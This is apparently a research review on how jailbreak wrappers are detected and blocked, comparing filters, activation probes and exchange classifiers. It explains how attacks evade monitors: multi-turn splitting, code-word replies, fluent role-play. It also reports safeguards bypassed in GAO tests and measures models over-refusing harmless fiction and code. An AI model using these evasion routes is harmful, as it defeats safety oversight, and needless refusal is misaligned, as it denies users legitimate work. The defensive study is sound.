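Attackers can reuse one wrapper for many requests, and *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) calls the reusable part a template. A persona prompt copied from a website keeps its phrasing, so a developer who has seen the prompt once can look for that phrasing or train a model against it.

Takemoto tried 24 handwritten jailbreak prompts per question on three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. At least one of them worked on 77.2% of the questions with the March version, 66.1% with the June version and 51.3% with the November version. The attack's short rewrites, generated afresh for each version, worked on more than 80% of the questions every time. The decline for handwritten prompts therefore probably came more from OpenAI's measures against familiar prompts than from the model becoming more cautious in general.

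On two other models, GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro, the handwritten jailbreak prompts did worse than the plain questions did with about as many attempts. With GPT-4, they succeeded on 35.4% of questions, compared with 46.9% for the plain questions. With Gemini-Pro, the rates were 45.6% and 55.9%. Takemoto attributes this to people having written many of the prompts for GPT-3.5. The models may also have recognised the prompts as jailbreaks, which is one possible reason for the negative resilience gaps in the MLCommons results.

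Phrase matching works less well once attackers change the wording. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested a blacklist of nine text patterns that covered persona prompts, commands to override the rules and signs of encoding. The test used Mistral-7B with ten role-play prompts and ten that disguised the request with codes or altered spelling. Successful jailbreaks fell only from ten to seven, although the patterns targeted these kinds of attack. With 20 prompts, a difference of three could easily be chance, and the automated judge was known to count some refusals as successes.

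### An elaborate set-up for a narrow demand

A novelist who asks for help with a scene usually has views about it, such as what the characters want and how it should end. In a jailbreak, the story is only a means to an answer, so much of the detail may concern the answer instead. The user might insist on complete steps or forbid the character to refuse. Several paragraphs of backstory may also lead to a single technical question.

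An attacker can't always remove these conditions without weakening the jailbreak. When Chowdhury and colleagues tested the parts of role-play prompts separately, the instructions raised harmful compliance far more than the persona did. The most suspicious-looking part of the prompt may therefore also be the most effective. However, nobody seems to have measured how reliably people notice a mismatch between set-up and demand, and many honest prompts have the same mismatch.

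Attackers can hide the mismatch by spreading the set-up over several messages. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested a monitor designed for this case. After each message i, it updates a running total:

Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ)

Here ℓᵢ is positive if the message looks more like part of an attack than part of a harmless conversation, and negative if the reverse is true. The monitor raises an alarm when G reaches a chosen threshold. If four messages score −0.5, 0.2, −0.3 and 0.4, G goes from 0 to 0.2, back to 0 and then to 0.4. Harmless-looking messages keep G low by cancelling evidence from earlier ones.

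The researchers split harmful goals across four messages and ran 1,000 conversations with each of six open models. The monitor flagged only about 12% of the successful jailbreaks. Four of the models had refused all 100 single-message jailbreaks in the study, but all six complied in some of the longer conversations. These attacks split up the request as well as the set-up, so they were harder to spot than a story that ends in an openly harmful question.

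### Instructions for reassembling the request

In a word game, the attacker has to tell the model how to recover the missing word. The attacker can reword that instruction but can't leave it out, and it looks odd outside an actual puzzle because people normally name the thing they are asking about. A code wrapper may need a similar instruction if it splits or encodes the request, but the instruction is less revealing in a program because ordinary software routinely joins and converts text.

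Encoded requests can also be statistically unusual. A perplexity filter measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pₜ)

where pₜ is the probability that the model gives to token t after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Pratap and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Alon and Kamfonas, in which nearly 90% of the machine-generated strings from one attack, GCG, had a perplexity above 1,000.

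Perplexity can miss a short stretch of nonsense in a long prompt. Suppose 980 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 10 and 20 garbled ones have a perplexity of 10,000. The formula averages logarithms, so the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 11.5. *Broken-Token* (2025) describes a version of the filter that avoids this by checking the text in sections, but itself proposes measuring the average number of characters per token. Common words are often single tokens, while scrambled text breaks into many short ones, which lowers the average. A word game written in ordinary English would barely affect either measure.

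In the most direct test so far, a perplexity filter found no sign of fluent role-play jailbreaks. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including personas, role-play and hypothetical scenarios. They checked the prompts with a filter that examined ten tokens at a time, using five different thresholds. The filter flagged none of the 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. They describe the boundary between attacks and harmless text as fully inverted, meaning that the attacks looked more predictable than the harmless text.

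The 3,000 records come from the same 100 prompts, repeated for six models and five thresholds, so they provide less evidence than 3,000 independent tests would. The study's success rates are even less reliable. The average attack success rate was 13.33% without a defence and 11.53% with the perplexity filter, and on the Phi-4 model it fell from 24% to 11%. The filter blocked nothing, so it can't have caused these drops, which probably reflect variation between runs.

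Length and perplexity can identify different jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks that added more tokens tended to have lower perplexity, with a rank correlation of −0.50. Some of the longest ciphers replace letters with repetitive symbols, which a language model can easily predict once the pattern is established. A filter that uses both measures, as Alon and Kamfonas's did, should therefore catch more ciphers than one that uses either alone. A short, fluent role-play would still be hard to detect because it scores low on both.

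Concealment is also harder to keep up during a long task. When Zhu and colleagues gave encoded instructions to a model working as an agent, it decoded them once and did the rest of the work in plain text, where a monitor could read it. Even after they told the model to stay in the cipher and showed it examples, between about a quarter and nearly three-quarters of its turns were in plain text, depending on the cipher. Its web searches also had to be in plain text to find anything.

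### A pattern in the activations

A defender who runs the model can examine its internals as well as the prompt. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) looked inside eight small models for differences in how they processed jailbreaks and harmless prompts. The models were three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, two of Mistral 7B, the related GPT-J-6B and GPT-JT-6B, and Mamba-2.8B, which has a different architecture. The jailbreaks mostly used personas, role-play and explicit instructions to ignore safety rules, and none came from PAIR or GCG.

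For each layer of a model, the researchers arranged the activations in a three-dimensional block, with dimensions for the prompts, the positions in the text and the activations at each position. They used tensor decomposition, a way of finding a few underlying patterns in such a block, to summarise each prompt in 20 numbers. They then trained a simple classifier to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts using these numbers. It did well in all eight models, even in the early layers.

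The researchers also tested whether the pattern could be used to stop jailbreaks. Their system estimated at each layer how likely the prompt was to be a jailbreak, and skipped the layers where the estimate exceeded 0.7. They tried this on a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety mechanisms removed, so that any protection would come from the new method. It stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and disrupted the replies to 6 of 100 harmless prompts. When the system skipped only the attention components, it stopped 61 jailbreaks and disrupted 8 harmless replies.

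These error rates would probably be higher in a real service. The test jailbreaks came from the same public collection as the training jailbreaks. "Stopped" includes replies that broke off or turned into gibberish, and Kadali and Papalexakis don't report how many of the 100 jailbreaks would have worked with no layers skipped. Most of the 22 misses were persona or role-play prompts, but so were many of the prompts in the collection, so this doesn't show that role-play is harder to detect than other wrappers.

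The pattern may reflect how jailbreaks are worded more than what they ask for. The classifiers can't depend on a conflict between refusing and complying, because they worked on models that had never learned to refuse anything. They also worked in early layers, which mainly capture local features of the text. If the classifiers had partly learned the style of public persona prompts, a new style could defeat them, much as rewording defeats a blacklist. By contrast, the harm signal that Zhao and colleagues measured tracks whether the request itself is harmful.

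Farzam and colleagues try to separate the request from its framing inside the model. They picture the model as weighing several considerations. The request determines the value v of each consideration, the framing determines its weight w, and the model complies if the weighted sum w · v is above some threshold. For example, if helpfulness has a value of +3, harm has a value of −5 and the threshold is 0, then weights of 0.5 each give a sum of −1 and the model refuses. If a story around the same request shifts the weights to 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harm, the sum rises to 1.4 and the model complies.

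One detector uses a small network trained on pairs of prompts that had either the same request or the same framing, but not both. The network splits a model's activations into two parts, one for the request and one for the framing. The detector flags prompts whose framing part looks unusual, and it did better than existing detectors on several families of models. It is closer to what a defender needs than a list of phrases, since it doesn't depend on particular words. But an unusual framing isn't necessarily harmful, and an attacker could choose a very ordinary one.

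### Which wrapper leaves which sign?

Few studies measure these signs separately for each wrapper, so much of this comparison is inference from how the wrappers work.

| Sign | Role-play | Fictional plan | Word game | Code completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra length | Often, if the persona comes with detailed rules | Varies, since a scene can be one sentence | Some, for the clues | Usually, for the surrounding program |
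| Repeated wording | Strong in prompts copied from websites | Weaker, since plots are easy to vary | Mainly in the puzzle's instructions | Mainly in the reused parts of the program |
| Elaborate set-up for a narrow demand | Common | Common | The puzzle itself is the set-up | Present, but looks like ordinary programming |
| Instruction to reassemble text | None | None | Always | Only if the request is split or encoded |
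| Pattern in the activations | Often detectable | Little direct evidence | No direct evidence | Weak harm and refusal signals before the reply |

The last entry for code completion is based on one attack, CodeAttack, which Chua and colleagues tested on two models. Role-play is the most studied and probably the easiest to catch when someone reuses a public prompt. A short, newly written fictional plan may show none of the five signs, though its request is still readable.

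### What a deployed classifier caught

Companies don't have to rely on these signs. Anthropic uses an exchange classifier, a separate model that judges each response together with its prompt. Zhu and colleagues tested their 28 jailbreaks against the latest version, using 25 harmful biology prompts and three models it protects (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6). They measured the evasion rate, the share of jailbroken exchanges that the classifier failed to block.

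Most of the jailbreaks had an evasion rate near zero on all three models. The main exception was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which evaded the classifier at least 92% of the time. The next best combination of evasion and answer quality came from a scenario wrapper that presents the question as part of an official security exercise. It reached 84% on two of the models. A few elaborate ciphers evaded the classifier 52% to 92% of the time, but the models lost about a third of their accuracy when using them.

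The many rates near zero don't prove that the wrappers were conspicuous. An exchange classifier also checks the response, so it can block a harmful answer to a prompt that looked innocent. Anthropic had also received most of these jailbreaks through its own testing programmes and could have trained the classifier on similar ones. The security exercise is more informative, because its request was in readable English and the classifier still let through 21 of 25 exchanges on two models.

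With 25 prompts, each one counts for four percentage points. If a jailbreak failed all 25 times, its true evasion rate could still be as high as about 11%, and even a rate near zero could be enough for an attacker willing to keep trying. The measure also doesn't require a harmful reply, so a refusal that the classifier allowed would count as evasion. The high rates may overstate how much harmful material got through.

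### Noticed but not stopped

Even if a safeguard notices a harmful request, the user may still get an answer. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that all four produced information that could help someone plan and carry out a violent attack or an attack on the electrical grid. GAO used research, surveillance and expert interviews to check that the plans were viable. According to GAO, the information wasn't new, but the chatbots could assemble it within hours instead of weeks or months.

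The testers' prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, including refusals, removal of information and account suspensions. The testers got around these safeguards each time with what GAO calls common techniques, and every platform produced a plan within 12 hours.

The public summary doesn't name the techniques, so it doesn't show whether the testers used role-play or another scenario wrapper. GAO's *Malicious Use of Generative AI*, a short guide from December 2025, includes methods that need no scenario, such as leading a chatbot towards harmful content in small steps or using other AI systems to refine the wording of a request.

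Whatever the testers used, the platforms had detected something wrong, but the testers could still continue. A refusal ends one exchange, but it also shows the user that the last wording failed, and the user can try another. Detection protects more if the service still acts on it later, for example by checking later messages more strictly or making it hard for a suspended user to return.

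## How do defences judge the request inside the wrapper?

A service that refused every prompt resembling a known jailbreak would also refuse legitimate prompts from novelists, puzzle makers and programmers, who write prompts of the same form every day and far outnumber attackers.

### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Suppose, to take an invented example, that a service receives a million prompts asking for fiction and that 1,000 of them contain a harmful request. A detector catches 95% of the harmful prompts, which is 950. If it also flags 2% of the 999,000 harmless ones, it produces 19,980 false positives, and the share of its flags that are correct is

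950 / (950 + 19,980) ≈ 4.5%

For every attacker it catches, the detector gets in the way of about 21 honest writers. Catching all 1,000 harmful prompts would raise the share only to 4.8%. Reducing the false positive rate helps much more. At 0.05%, there are about 500 false positives, and the share becomes

950 / (950 + 500) ≈ 66%

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how rare attacks are. If only 100 of the million prompts were harmful, about 16% of the flags would be correct, even at the lower false positive rate.

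### How often do defences refuse harmless fiction and code?

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that compares each prompt with about 2,400 stored jailbreak prompts and with summaries of 30 papers on attacks, and also checks the replies. The defence caught 93.9% of jailbreaks aimed at an older open model, while Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, caught 72.0%. But it also flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. At these rates, about 5.5% of GuardrailAgent's flags in the invented example would be correct, compared with about 42% of Llama Guard 4's. The 42% figure is uncertain because it depends on a single harmless prompt that Llama Guard 4 flagged.

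Two of GuardrailAgent's false positives were harmless role-play prompts. One asked the model to act as a software engineer and suggest a debugging exercise for interns, and the other asked it to act as a guide in Rome and suggest a one-day itinerary. They resembled stored prompts about a coding mentor and an adventure trip. The published parts of those prompts look harmless too, so the public collection they came from may include prompts that were never jailbreaks.

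The most recent evidence on fiction is a handful of cases. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026) tested models on design tasks for interactive stories. Claude Fable 5 blocked four harmless prompts, two of them puzzle tasks, as dangerous cyber content, and blocked them again on several retries. An OpenAI image model refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Some of the refusals in the study disappeared on a retry, and others only after the researchers added that the content was fictitious. Jailbreakers make the same claim, so a model that accepts it from a game designer may also accept it from an attacker.

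Defences seem to cause few refusals of ordinary programming work unless they rely on vague warning signs. *SkillShield* (2026), which adds security rules to the instructions of coding agents, measured refusals on 731 harmless software tasks with six models. Five existing defences caused no safety refusals. Rules that named specific dangerous commands caused refusals on 0.11% to 0.14% of tasks on average. Rules based on broader signals from past failures caused more, and one set made one model refuse 16.3% of the tasks.

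Harmless requests that sound like security work are harder to judge. *PurpCode* (2025) introduces a model trained to write secure code and tests it on 750 requests for code that a model could mistake for an attack tool, and 589 short coding requests containing security terms. The model handled more than 90% of them appropriately.

Another common test, XSTest, uses harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Two recent classifiers that weigh the case for and against a prompt being harmful wrongly flagged 4.80% (*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, 2026) and 4.00% (*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, 2026) of these prompts. The rates on ordinary traffic should be lower, because XSTest's prompts were written to cause this mistake. Jordan (2026),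 in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, calls the older tests of this kind close to saturated because chat models now do so well on them.

Fiction also causes the opposite error, where a defence misses a harmful request. The classifier in *GLiGuard* (2026) missed several harmful requests inside elaborate stories and personas. It reads each prompt on its own, so it also missed prompts that were harmful only in light of earlier messages. Some of its apparent errors were mistakes in the test labels. For example, a request for the personal data of Frodo Baggins, a fictional character, was labelled harmful.

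A defence that checks only the form of a prompt will keep making both kinds of mistake. Researchers have tried several ways of judging the request inside the wrapper.

### Working back to the hidden aim

Pu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface-Level Detection*, train the model to identify how a wrapper has changed the request. They broke 13 jailbreak techniques down into 21 "meta-operations", basic manipulations such as replacing a word or translating a sentence. New jailbreaks often recombine old manipulations, so a model trained to identify them may also recognise new combinations.

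Each training example contains a prompt, a chain of reasoning and a safe response. The reasoning starts with the whole prompt, including its structure, tone and context. If something is odd, such as strange phrasing or parts that don't fit together, the model searches the suspicious passages for meta-operations and checks whether the real aim differs from the apparent one. The training data also include harmless prompts, so the model can learn that unusual prompts are sometimes harmless.

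In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same prompt. Each answer earns a point for being correct and another for reasoning consistently, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. The model also earns a small bonus for proposing manipulations outside the original 21, which should help it handle new attacks.

The table gives attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on requests from JailbreakBench. SafeDecoding is an older defence that makes safer words more likely as the model writes. The list of meta-operations covers the first two attacks but not the last two.

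| Attack | Type of wrapper | No defence | SafeDecoding | Meta-operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | Nested scenario | 93.92% | 7.89% | 1.00% |
| CodeAttack | Code completion | 78.66% | 5.13% | 1.03% |
| SeqAR | Series of characters | 93.22% | 8.39% | 4.06% |
| FlipAttack | Rearranged text | 94.35% | 10.45% | 6.32% |

The improvement over no defence is enormous, but SafeDecoding had already achieved most of it. A perplexity filter changed none of these rates.

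The training also reduced false positives. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, Qwen2.5-7B refused 15.14% before training and 8.15% afterwards. A defence that only reminds the model to be safe raised refusals to 29.31%. Reasoning about what a prompt is really asking for seems to help the model both refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, though it adds about 13% to the time per token.

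How well a model resists unfamiliar attacks depends on which manipulations it was trained on. In a separate test, Pu and colleagues trained models on the manipulations from only two or three attacks. Training on those from ReNeLLM and CodeAttack protected well against other attacks, but training on those from PAIR and FlipAttack helped less. The paper gives two different final rates for SeqAR on Qwen2.5-7B. The 2.32% in the breakdown by training stage is probably an error, because it matches the main table's figure for Llama 3.1 8B. All the tests used single prompts, so they don't cover a request spread over a conversation.

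### Rebuilding the request

The defence in *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs a structural check and a semantic check, and doesn't have to identify the jailbreak trick.

For the structural check, a language model breaks the prompt Q into a structured summary S, which lists the pieces of content it can find. A second step writes a new request, Q̂, using only S. A third compares Q̂ with Q to see whether anything important is missing. Suppose the question about cutting down a stop sign is split into pieces and scattered through a program. The summary might record only that the user wants the program finished, so the rebuilt request would leave out the sign. The check treats this mismatch as evidence of concealment, even though no step has identified what the user wanted.

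The semantic check tests whether the original prompt is harmful. The system blocks the prompt if either check fails. It holds back the protected model's answer until both checks finish, but they run while the model is writing, so the extra delay was only about 5% in a small test.

Yin and colleagues support the structural check with a short proof that if two different prompts produce the same summary, no method can reliably rebuild both from the summary alone. But the proof doesn't show that harmful prompts lose more information than harmless ones when summarised, and a long, untidy program from an honest user might also be rebuilt with parts missing.

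The two checks catch different attacks, as the success rates on Qwen2.5-72B show.

| Attack | No defence | Structural check only | Semantic check only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack | 15.2% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| PAIR | 45.1% | 34.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| DAN | 42.8% | 42.3% | 32.6% | 24.9% |

The 15.2% for CodeAttack is an average that includes plain requests and several weak versions. The strongest version succeeded 96.9% of the time without a defence and 0.2% of the time with both checks.

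The defence fails mainly on DAN. A persona prompt is coherent English and survives the rebuilding intact, so the structural check has nothing to detect. The 24.9% success rate with both checks may even be too low. On its own, the structural check lowered DAN's success rate by only half a percentage point, so adding it to the semantic check should have left a rate of about 32%, unless the results varied a lot between runs.

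DoubtProbe wrongly refused 2.2% of ordinary instructions and 1.6% of the harmless but suspicious-looking prompts from OR-Bench. SmoothLLM, a defence that alters copies of the prompt at random, cut DAN's success to 1.5% but refused more than 95% of the harmless prompts in both sets. Still, 2% was the higher false positive rate in the invented example, and at that rate more than nine in ten flags were wrong. Neither test set concentrates on puzzles, fiction or unfinished programs, so the false positive rate for people who use those forms is unknown.

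Attacks that could adapt to the defence did better. On 100 harmful requests, three automated attacks that kept revising their prompts succeeded 4%, 10% and 22% of the time.

### Separating goal from framing

Farzam and colleagues built a dataset called GoalFrameBench to train their network to separate a prompt's goal from its framing in a model's activations. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite harmful and harmless prompts, keeping either the goal or the framing and changing the other. For example, the goal of cheating in online exams appears both as a plain request and as part of a film script. Including the plain versions, the dataset has 6,269 prompts, which form 86,824 pairs with the same goal and 89,419 with the same framing.

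The network turns the activations into goal numbers and framing numbers, and its training loss has three parts:

loss = contrast + λ₁ × overlap + λ₂ × reconstruction error

The contrast term pushes prompts with the same goal towards similar goal numbers, and does the same for framing. The overlap term penalises information that appears in both sets of numbers. The last term penalises failure to recover the original activations from the two sets. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms.

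The numbers only partly separate framing from goal. In Llama 3 8B, differences in framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing numbers, but differences in goal explained 18%. The goal numbers were cleaner, with goal explaining 37% of their variation and framing 18%.

The detector, FrameShield, learns the usual range of framing numbers from about 1,200 harmless prompts. Its better version classified between 74% and 94% of GoalFrameBench prompts correctly across eight models. JBShield, an earlier detector that also reads activations, classified 59% to 75% correctly.

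Farzam and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of harmless framings, so their defence should flag about 5% of harmless prompts. At that rate, fewer than 2% of the flags in the invented example would be correct. A higher threshold would reduce false positives but miss more attacks.

FrameShield uses only the framing numbers, so a screenwriter and an attacker who use the same film-script framing should get similar scores. Checking the goal numbers for harm would be closer to judging the request. This may well be feasible, because the harm signal that Chowdhury and colleagues found at the words of role-play requests also persisted in a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. About 74% of it remained there even when role-play had turned a refusal into compliance.

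### Judging the response with its prompt

The defences described so far mainly examine the prompt, so they have to predict what the model will write, whereas Anthropic's classifiers also check the response. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started with a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and buying restricted chemicals is not. They used a language model without safety training to generate prompts and answers for every category, then varied these by translating, rewording and adding known jailbreaks. They trained two classifiers on the results, one for prompts and one for responses. The response classifier updates its score at every token and can stop an answer partway through.

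Invited testers attacked an early version for more than 3,000 hours, and none found a jailbreak that made it answer all ten target questions in reasonable detail. However, this version also refused far too many harmless requests. A later version blocked over 95% of jailbreaks that were not in its training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

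Cunningham and colleagues found in 2026 that defences can miss attacks when they judge the prompt and response separately. An attacker can scatter a request through a program so that the prompt looks harmless, and can also have the model answer in code words or riddles so that the response looks harmless too. For example, if a prompt establishes that "loaf" means a stop sign, the reply might explain how to loosen the bolts and lift the loaf away. That reply makes sense only to someone who has also read the prompt.

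An exchange classifier takes both the prompt and the response as input. It checks the prompt first, then checks the response alongside the prompt, in batches, as the model writes it. This also helps with requests split into pieces, because the model often reassembles the pieces at the start of its answer. Anthropic didn't need a special training method, since its existing prompt classifier worked well when also given the response.

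Cunningham and colleagues compared systems by paying testers to look for jailbreaks that worked on eight questions about weapons. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when an attack got a system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
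|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.01871 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small, then large exchange classifier | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The exchange classifier roughly halved the rate of vulnerabilities found, from 0.01871 to 0.00885 per thousand queries, but the lower figure is based on only two vulnerabilities. At the old rate, testers would be expected to find about four in 226,000 queries, with roughly a one-in-five chance of finding two or fewer. The three newer systems together provide better evidence, with eight vulnerabilities where about 19 would be expected at the old rate. Even this comparison is rough, because the questions and payments changed between some of the tests.

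The last system in the table is the one Anthropic designed for everyday use, and it combines reading activations with judging the exchange. A probe, which is a simple formula applied to the model's own activations, scores every exchange at almost no cost. It sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score is

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

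Out of a million exchanges, about 55,000 would get the closer check and about 500 would be refused. So when the probe wrongly flags an honest user's exchange, the check takes some extra computing, but the user usually still gets an answer. The combination works better than either the probe or the classifier alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking this system. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no jailbreak that drew reasonably detailed answers to all eight questions. But experts outside the paid programme found such a jailbreak for the system with two exchange classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Boundary Point Jailbreaking later evaded Anthropic's classifiers as well.

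The 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the system recorded its decisions without acting on them. It includes any harmful exchanges that the system was right to flag, so the false positive rate must be slightly lower. But the 0.05% is an average over everything people ask Claude, and the rate for thriller writers could be much higher. Comparing it with the 0.38% from 2025 also overstates the improvement, because Anthropic's newer version of the separate classifiers already refused only 0.073%.

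These systems cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They aren't meant to stop a scam letter or usable propaganda written for a fictional character. Building a classifier for those subjects would be harder, because ordinary fiction contains far more fraud and hatred than weapons chemistry.

### Matching the defence to the wrapper

No study has tested all of these defences on the four wrappers, so the matches below are partly inference.

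| Wrapper | Most suitable defence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Harm signal in the activations, backed by an exchange classifier | Rewording the request can weaken the signal |
| Fictional plan | Exchange classifier | Misses harms outside the categories it covers |
| Word game | Exchange classifier, or reasoning about meta-operations | Fails if the defence can't solve the puzzle |
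| Code completion | Structural check, or reasoning about meta-operations | Unknown false positive rate on honest programs |

With role-play, a defender can look for the harm signal directly. DoubtProbe's structural check is the wrong tool here, as the DAN results show.

A fictional plan is easier to judge from the finished scene than from the prompt. If a scene shows a thief breaking into a museum but includes no usable detail, an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and response together, can allow it even if the prompt looked suspicious. This also helps novelists avoid being blocked when they ask for such scenes.

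In a word game, a classifier can't work out what the code word means without seeing the prompt. It also has to be capable enough to solve the puzzle, which is the "safety-capability parity" that Wei and colleagues called for. A structural check may not help, because rebuilding a short puzzle can leave all its clues in place.

The structural check and the meta-operations training have their strongest results on code completion, where CodeAttack succeeds about 1% of the time or less. Both were tested on a published attack with fairly small sets of requests. Half of a badly organised project, pasted in by a programmer and with text split across a dozen variables, would be a good test of either method.
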